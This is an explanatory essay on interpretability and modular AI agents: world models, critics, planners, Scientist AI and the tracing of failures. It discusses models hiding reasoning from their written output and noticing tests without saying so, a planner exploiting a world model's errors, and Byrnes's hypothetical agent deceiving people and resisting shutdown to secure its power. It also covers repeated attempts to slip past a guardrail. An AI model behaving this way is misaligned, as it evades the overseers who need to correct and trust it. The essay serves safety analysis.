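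This reuse is efficient, but it makes edits risky. An engineer who weakened the feature to correct an error in sums could also introduce errors into the dates in references, and wouldn't think to test those without knowing that the feature is used there too. The feature always adds digits, but the result can be an answer or a step towards one. In (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to output "9" and also contribute to the calculation that leads to 27. Other features, which represent the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger.

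Some edits were more selective. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Replacing Texas with California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. In another experiment, the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers could separately change the operation from antonym to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", or the language. To get synonyms, they had to make the new features about four times as active as normal, a much larger disturbance than anything in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing it will steer behaviour.

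Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks neural networks are much tidier than most researchers in the field believe. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The checks treat a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activity as two separate cases. About 90% of the cases had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% had two related jobs. In 2023, OpenAI researchers using an automated method could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined. Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and newer model designs, and warns that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

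Even if the estimate is right, a neuron with one subject can still have more than one role, as some features in the chess network may. For example, one neuron described in the essay responds to text about the *Titanic* and is often active when the next word will be "boat". Neurons that are easy to name would make a network easier to understand, but would not divide it into a predictor, a judge and a planner.

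Names can also be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues collect similar failures in AI research, where common methods, including some that intervene on a network, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. The rhyme study meets this standard better than most, because improvisation was a clear alternative and the edits at later tokens were evidence against improvisation.

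### Plans that written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the easiest way to look for a plan. In RAP, the text is a reliable record because the search software can access nothing else. If a predicted position is wrong, the software acts on it anyway, and a reader can find the error. A single model that reasons and answers by itself can also use internal activity that never appears in the text, as Claude did with its rhyme.

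A language model can describe its own methods incorrectly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Its features showed a different method, in which one group estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. The researchers point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. An explanation written after the answer can easily be wrong, because the answer doesn't depend on it. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, but may leave out other things that also affect it.

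Newer models seem to leave more out of their written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The update also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Harmless-looking written reasoning is now weaker evidence that a model has no other plan, though neither result shows that it is useless.

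This is one reason the team has changed direction. The team used to aim mainly to explain a network fully by dividing it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

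Translating a model's internal activity into words has proved easier. One tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a middle layer would affect the model's later output, and uses the estimate to list the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that first sorts the activity into clusters and largely ignores those that give poor readings. This version was better than the original at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Anthropic also reports finding a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts that do not appear in its output.

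In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model under study. The first translates a piece of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

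Training rewards the two copies for accurate reconstruction, whether or not their descriptions are true, so they could also develop wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main cases with other methods. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already based on tools that turn activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

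## Agents built from separate parts

The most basic division in an agent built from parts is between predicting and choosing. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, calls a world model descriptive because it approximates how states change under actions, and a planner normative because it chooses actions to serve an objective. A weather simulator, for example, is a world model with no planner. Anyone who confuses the model with the planner cannot tell whether a failure came from wrong predictions, a wrong objective or poor search, and will find it hard to reuse one model with many planners.

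### Separating the world from the task

*World–Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (Sebastián, Pfisterer et al., 2026) divides a robot's policy in a similar way, into world factors and task factors. World factors, such as how the robot's joints move, what its sensors detect and where obstacles are, stay the same whatever the robot is trying to do. Task factors include which goal to pursue first, when to accept a short-term disadvantage and which robot should take which role.

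Their justification comes from Bayesian model comparison, which asks how probable the data would be under a type of model, averaged over all the settings the model could have had. A model with a huge range of possible settings spreads its probability thinly, so it loses the comparison unless it fits the data much better. For a divided policy and a single network trained as a whole, the comparison is roughly

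log(evidence for divided / evidence for single) ≈ log( V(single) / (V(world) · V(task)) ) + L(divided) − L(single)

V is the range of settings a part could have had before training, and L is the log probability of the data under the best settings. If the single network's range is a million times larger than that of the separate parts, its best fit must make the data a million times more probable for the two to score equally.

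The argument assumes that facts about the world stay the same when the task changes, and that engineers can write those facts down completely, so that V(world) is about 1. Sebastián and colleagues present it as a motivation under these assumptions, not a general proof. The formula leaves out how many settings fit the data well after training. Large networks often have many such settings, which would reduce their disadvantage.

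Some facts don't belong clearly to either side. The best way for a robot to grasp a hammer depends on the hammer's shape and weight, and on whether the robot will drive a nail or pass the hammer to a teammate.

The world part of their system is a graph called AICON. Some of its components estimate quantities such as an object's position, and others encode known relationships between them, such as the geometry of an arm. A task adds a value to minimize, such as the distance between a gripper and an object. The system then calculates how a small change in each motor command would affect this value along each route through the graph. One route might reduce the value directly, while another might improve an estimate the robot needs. Without learning, AICON follows the route with the steepest slope at that moment.

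The task part is a small network that learns to combine the routes:

new command = old command − Ξ · Σ κₚ ∇ₚ

∇ₚ is the slope of the cost along route p, κₚ is the weight the network gives that route, and Ξ is a matrix that can redirect the movement, such as around an obstacle. The experiments used a simpler version, in which the networks picked one direction from a short list and, in two of the three tasks, also set the step size. The robot never compares sequences of future actions, so its policy has separate parts but does not plan in the narrower sense.

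| Task | What makes it hard | Successful trials on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A drone finds targets and a ground robot collects them | Little, since a simple rule is nearly optimal | 16 of 16 |
| One arm hands an object to another around an obstacle | The pull towards the object opposes the push away from the obstacle | 9 of 10 |
| Robots stand on pressure plates to let others through a door | Identical robots have to take different roles | 7 of 8 |

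In simulation, four types of network that learned motor commands from scratch scored close to zero on all three tasks. The divided system learned from rewards or from only ten demonstrations per task. A search policy trained with two to six targets did only 5% worse with ten targets, and a handover policy trained with one obstacle still worked well with four. However, engineers had given the divided system geometry and sensor models that the other networks had to learn. A fairer test of the division itself would compare the divided system with an undivided policy given the same knowledge.

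For the trials on real robots, the researchers replaced the simulated sensors with physical ones and left the learned policies unchanged. In the failed pressure-plate trial, the robots got stuck between two stages of the task. The researchers traced this failure to the task part, because the robots' estimates of the world were accurate throughout and the same failure had occurred in simulation. The handover failed because the policy required a movement beyond the limits of the arm's motors. The graph did not include those limits, so the world part was incomplete.

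### A learned planner on a frozen world model

Robots that work from camera images usually have to learn their world models. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, take a trained world model, freeze it, and train two more parts to use it. A critic estimates how many steps remain between a state and the goal. A planner revises a sequence of 25 actions. Their system, RP1, makes a decision as follows:

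1. It starts with a plan in which every number is zero.
2. The world model predicts the state at the end of the plan.
3. The critic estimates the steps remaining from that state, and the system calculates how a small change to each action would alter the estimate.
4. The planner uses the plan, the estimate and these slopes to produce a better plan.
5. After eight revisions, the robot carries out the whole plan.

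The planner never receives the current state or the goal directly, so it has to learn to improve plans instead of memorising which action suits which situation. Its interface with the other parts is fairly narrow, consisting of one estimate, plus a slope for each number in the plan.

Many planners have no critic and instead measure the straight-line distance between the predicted state and the goal in the world model's internal representation. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction does not make this distance meaningful, so even a perfect model of how the world changes does not determine which outcome a planner should prefer. Suppose one goal is two units to the right of the predicted state and another is three units up. An engineer can stretch the horizontal axis tenfold and adjust the predictor to match. Its predictions are as accurate as before, but the first goal is now 20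 units away and the second, still three units away, has become the closer one.

The standard search in the comparison is the cross-entropy method. In each of 30 rounds, it samples 300 plans, keeps the best 30, and samples the next round's plans near those. It therefore runs the world model through 9,000 plans per decision, compared with nine for RP1. The table shows success rates with a world model called LeWorldModel.

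| Task | Search using straight-line distance | Search using the critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal 100 steps away, possibly through a doorway | 13.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Moving a two-part arm to a precise position | 80.3% | 63.3% | 95.3% |
| Moving a cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
| Moving a cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |

The cube success rates overstate the robot's ability, because a robot that does nothing succeeds 56.0% of the time at 25 steps and 45.3% at 100. RP1 was 13 times faster than the standard search when one planner ran alone, and 67 times faster when 50 shared a processor. RP1 trained entirely on recorded data, but the researchers ran 43,200 simulated episodes for each setting to choose which saved version to use.

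The arm task shows that parts can depend on each other even when an engineer can separate them. The critic made the standard search worse, but RP1 got the best result in the table's second row using the same critic. RP1's planner had trained with the critic and may have learned when not to rely on it, which a fixed search procedure cannot do.

Training a planner against a frozen world model also teaches it to exploit the model's errors. In the cube task, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the gripper would pick up the cube even when it missed. More search would not have helped the planner avoid such plans, because the model predicted that they would succeed.

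Sommer and Schilling corrected the world model instead. They ran the planner, added 3,600 of its episodes to the training data, trained the world model further and then retrained the planner. At 25 steps, the success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0%. With another world model, PLDM, it rose from 85.3% to 93.3% after two rounds. The correction reduced the exploitation without eliminating it and required changing both the world model and the planner.

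### What engineers can change alone

| System | What can change alone | What requires more work |
|---|---|---|
| World–task factorisation | Sensors, obstacles and, within limits, the number of robots | A new task needs new costs and a new learned policy |
| RP1 | The particular goal, or the planner itself | A new world model needs a new critic and planner, and a much longer distance to the goal needs retraining |
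| Hand-designed search | The world model, the measure of success or the amount of search | The search settings may need tuning, and each decision takes far more computation |

A learned planner is therefore faster and more accurate, but somewhat less modular. The policies in RP1 and the robot system do not work with every world model an engineer might attach.

To make a world model more widely reusable, *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) translated robot commands into phrases such as "move 2 left and 4 up", so that one model could learn from different robots and from ordinary videos. Standard search with this model succeeded 72.1% of the time on average across five simulated tests, compared with 64.6% for the best method that trained a separate model for each domain.

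The researchers then trained the same predictor further to output actions along with predicted futures. The new policy performed about as well as one based on a video generator and was up to 5.5 times faster, but it uses a single network both to predict and to choose actions. Where speed matters, developers have an incentive to merge parts they could have kept separate.

### LeCun's architecture and its fixed cost

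The same division appears in proposals for much more capable AI. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that would learn and plan with a world model. Slides by LeCun from the same year give each of its six modules a job:

| Module | Job |
|---|---|
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for a task |
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world |
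| World model | Predicts future states |
| Cost | Calculates the agent's "discomfort" |
| Actor | Finds the best sequence of actions |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs |

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that every module is differentiable. As in RP1, the system can therefore calculate how a small change in one module's input would affect an objective, and pass that information back to earlier modules.

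The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that measures present discomfort, such as a low battery, physical damage or the sight of a person in pain. A trainable critic predicts how much intrinsic cost the agent will face later. The actor looks for actions that keep both the present and predicted costs low. LeCun wants designers to control the agent's behaviour by writing its basic drives into the intrinsic cost. Because learning cannot alter these drives, the agent should not drift towards bad behaviour.

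Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that such an agent could cause serious harm even if every module worked as designed. An agent with a drive to avoid a low battery might realise that people could refuse to recharge it. It would then have a reason to secure its own power supply, by deceiving people if necessary. Pain and curiosity could give it similar reasons to seek control.

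Leaving out those drives would not solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for learning, and even a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Designers could add drives that favour kindness, but LeCun's paper only sketches them.

Byrnes tries to fill in the details by supposing that people rate video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, and that engineers train a network on the ratings and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. That network might give an excellent score to a scene of people strapped to beds, on heroin drips, thanking the agent for the drug. The network would have to score scenes unlike any that people had rated, and the critic would have to evaluate plans unlike any the agent had tried. The actor would search for the plans that scored best, including any that scored well only because of an error by the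 network or the critic.

The same process led RP1 to attempt grasps that missed. That error was about what would happen, so the researchers could compare the prediction with the real outcome and retrain the model. An error about what is good can't be checked against such a record, so people have to recognise it themselves. Freezing the intrinsic cost protects good drives from change, but it also preserves any mistakes.

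Byrnes considers this problem unsolved but not impossible, since human brains must have some mechanism that produces kindness. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might address the criticisms.

In the discussion of the post, Byrnes also argues that separate parts are useful even if the world model and the critic are each an unreadable mass of numbers. Engineers still know where each is stored, what role it plays and how training updates it, which gives them more ways to intervene than they would have with an undivided network.

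A reader objected that the parts' names could mislead. The actor and critic might each learn a partial world model, and information about values could end up in the part called the world model. The actor might also pursue something other than what the critic measures. The experiments on actor-critic agents support this objection, since separate actors still contained information about future reward. But the objection is weaker for a frozen part, such as the world model in RP1, because later training for a task cannot add information to it.

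### A predictor without an actor

In 2025, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system without an actor that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. Another would answer questions using all of those theories. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the approach.

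Taking several theories into account matters most when they disagree about a danger. Suppose that a theory with a probability of 90% gives an experiment a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while a theory with a probability of 10% gives it a 30% chance. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031

or about 3%. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would report 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a predictor to help scientists, and also as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated risk is too high.

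The main difficulty is that a predictor becomes part of an agent when it is used to choose actions. Someone could write a short program that generates 1,000 plans for making money, uses the predictor to estimate each plan's chance of success, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor still had none. Similarly, MuZero's dynamics function has no goal beyond its reward predictions, but it becomes part of a strong player when combined with a search procedure.

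The program would also tend to select plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose that every plan has a true chance of success of 10%, and the predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best-looking of 1,000 plans would then seem to have about a 26% chance. Errors that would hardly matter in a single estimate matter much more when a planner picks the highest of many, because it tends to pick one with an unusually large error.

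A guardrail faces similar pressure if an agent can revise a blocked action and try again. If a harmful action has a one in 1,000 chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the agent has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the guardrail in 1,000 attempts. The people running the system could limit the number of attempts or treat repeated refusals as a warning. The predictor's safety therefore depends on the system around it as well as on its own design.

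### Goals, plans and means from different sources

An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. As owencb (2024), in *Decomposing Agency*, points out, these do not all have to come from the same place. People already divide them up in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the helper supplies | What the other party supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A coach advises a client | Planning | Goals, knowledge of the situation and means |
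| A doctor diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment at home | Knowledge of the situation and planning | Goals and means |
| An employee builds a website to an employer's brief | Means, with some local knowledge and planning | Goals and the wider plan |
| An executor carries out a will | Knowledge, planning and means | Goals |

AI could make such divisions more complete. A mapping app already plans routes to whatever destination its user enters, and a program built around a language model often receives its goal as a written instruction. The post's most important suggestion for safety is that a system might produce useful plans for any goal without having goals of its own. People can do something similar when they work out how a burglar would enter their house so that they can choose better locks.

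*Decomposing Agency* acknowledges that such a planner may be hard to build. Training a system to plan well across many subjects could give it goals, which might distort its advice. Its developers could also add hidden goals deliberately. A planner may have harmless biases, such as never suggesting anything illegal, so an overseer would have to distinguish these from an attempt to gain power. A co-author of the post later wrote that it raises many more questions than it answers, and that its main use is to prevent confused assumptions about future AI.

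A reader objected on practical grounds that what an agent needs to know depends on its goal, and that capable agents plan how to find out more. Knowledge, goals and planning can still sit in separate parts, but parts that have adapted to each other should work better than parts combined freely. Experiments support this. RP1's planner made better use of its critic than standard search did, and MuZero performed badly when researchers replaced the search its learned parts had trained with.

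The size of this penalty matters because developers compete. If a divided agent costs slightly more to run, a company may accept that in return for being able to inspect it. If the agent is several times slower or much less capable, as can happen with separate search, companies will be tempted to merge the parts. The penalty also varies by task, and in Sebastián and colleagues' experiments the divided system did far better than the undivided ones.

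### Tracing a failure to its source

Separate parts let an overseer test different explanations for a failure. The recorded plan shows the actions the agent considered, the outcome it predicted and the score it gave that outcome, so the overseer can check each in turn.

| Check | A failed check points to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the predicted outcome occur? | The world model | RP1 expected a gripper that had missed to pick up the cube |
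| Did the score reflect what people wanted? | The goal or critic | Straight-line distance ignored the wall between two rooms |
| Could another search have found a better-scoring plan with the same model and score? | The search | In the precise arm task, one search succeeded 66.0% of the time and another 80.3% |

Each result suggests a different repair. More search would not correct the false prediction about the cube, and straight-line distance would still ignore the wall even if the predictions were better. If the policy were undivided, the overseer might see only that the robot had failed.

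The checks are less conclusive when several parts are slightly wrong. A small prediction error might matter only because the critic overvalues the predicted state and the planner has learned to look for such states. Similarly, engineers can debug many components of a self-driving car separately, but they still need extensive road tests to find problems that arise when the components interact.

Tracing a failure also requires somebody to notice it. The agent in Byrnes's example could predict correctly that its actions would secure its power supply, give that outcome the score its designers had specified, and find an efficient plan. An overseer who checked the predictions and the planning would find nothing wrong. Checking the score would reveal the problem only if the overseer compared it with what people wanted instead of with the function the designers had written. Because the plan is explicit,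 the overseer could make that comparison before the agent acted, but someone would still have to recognise that the plan was harmful.
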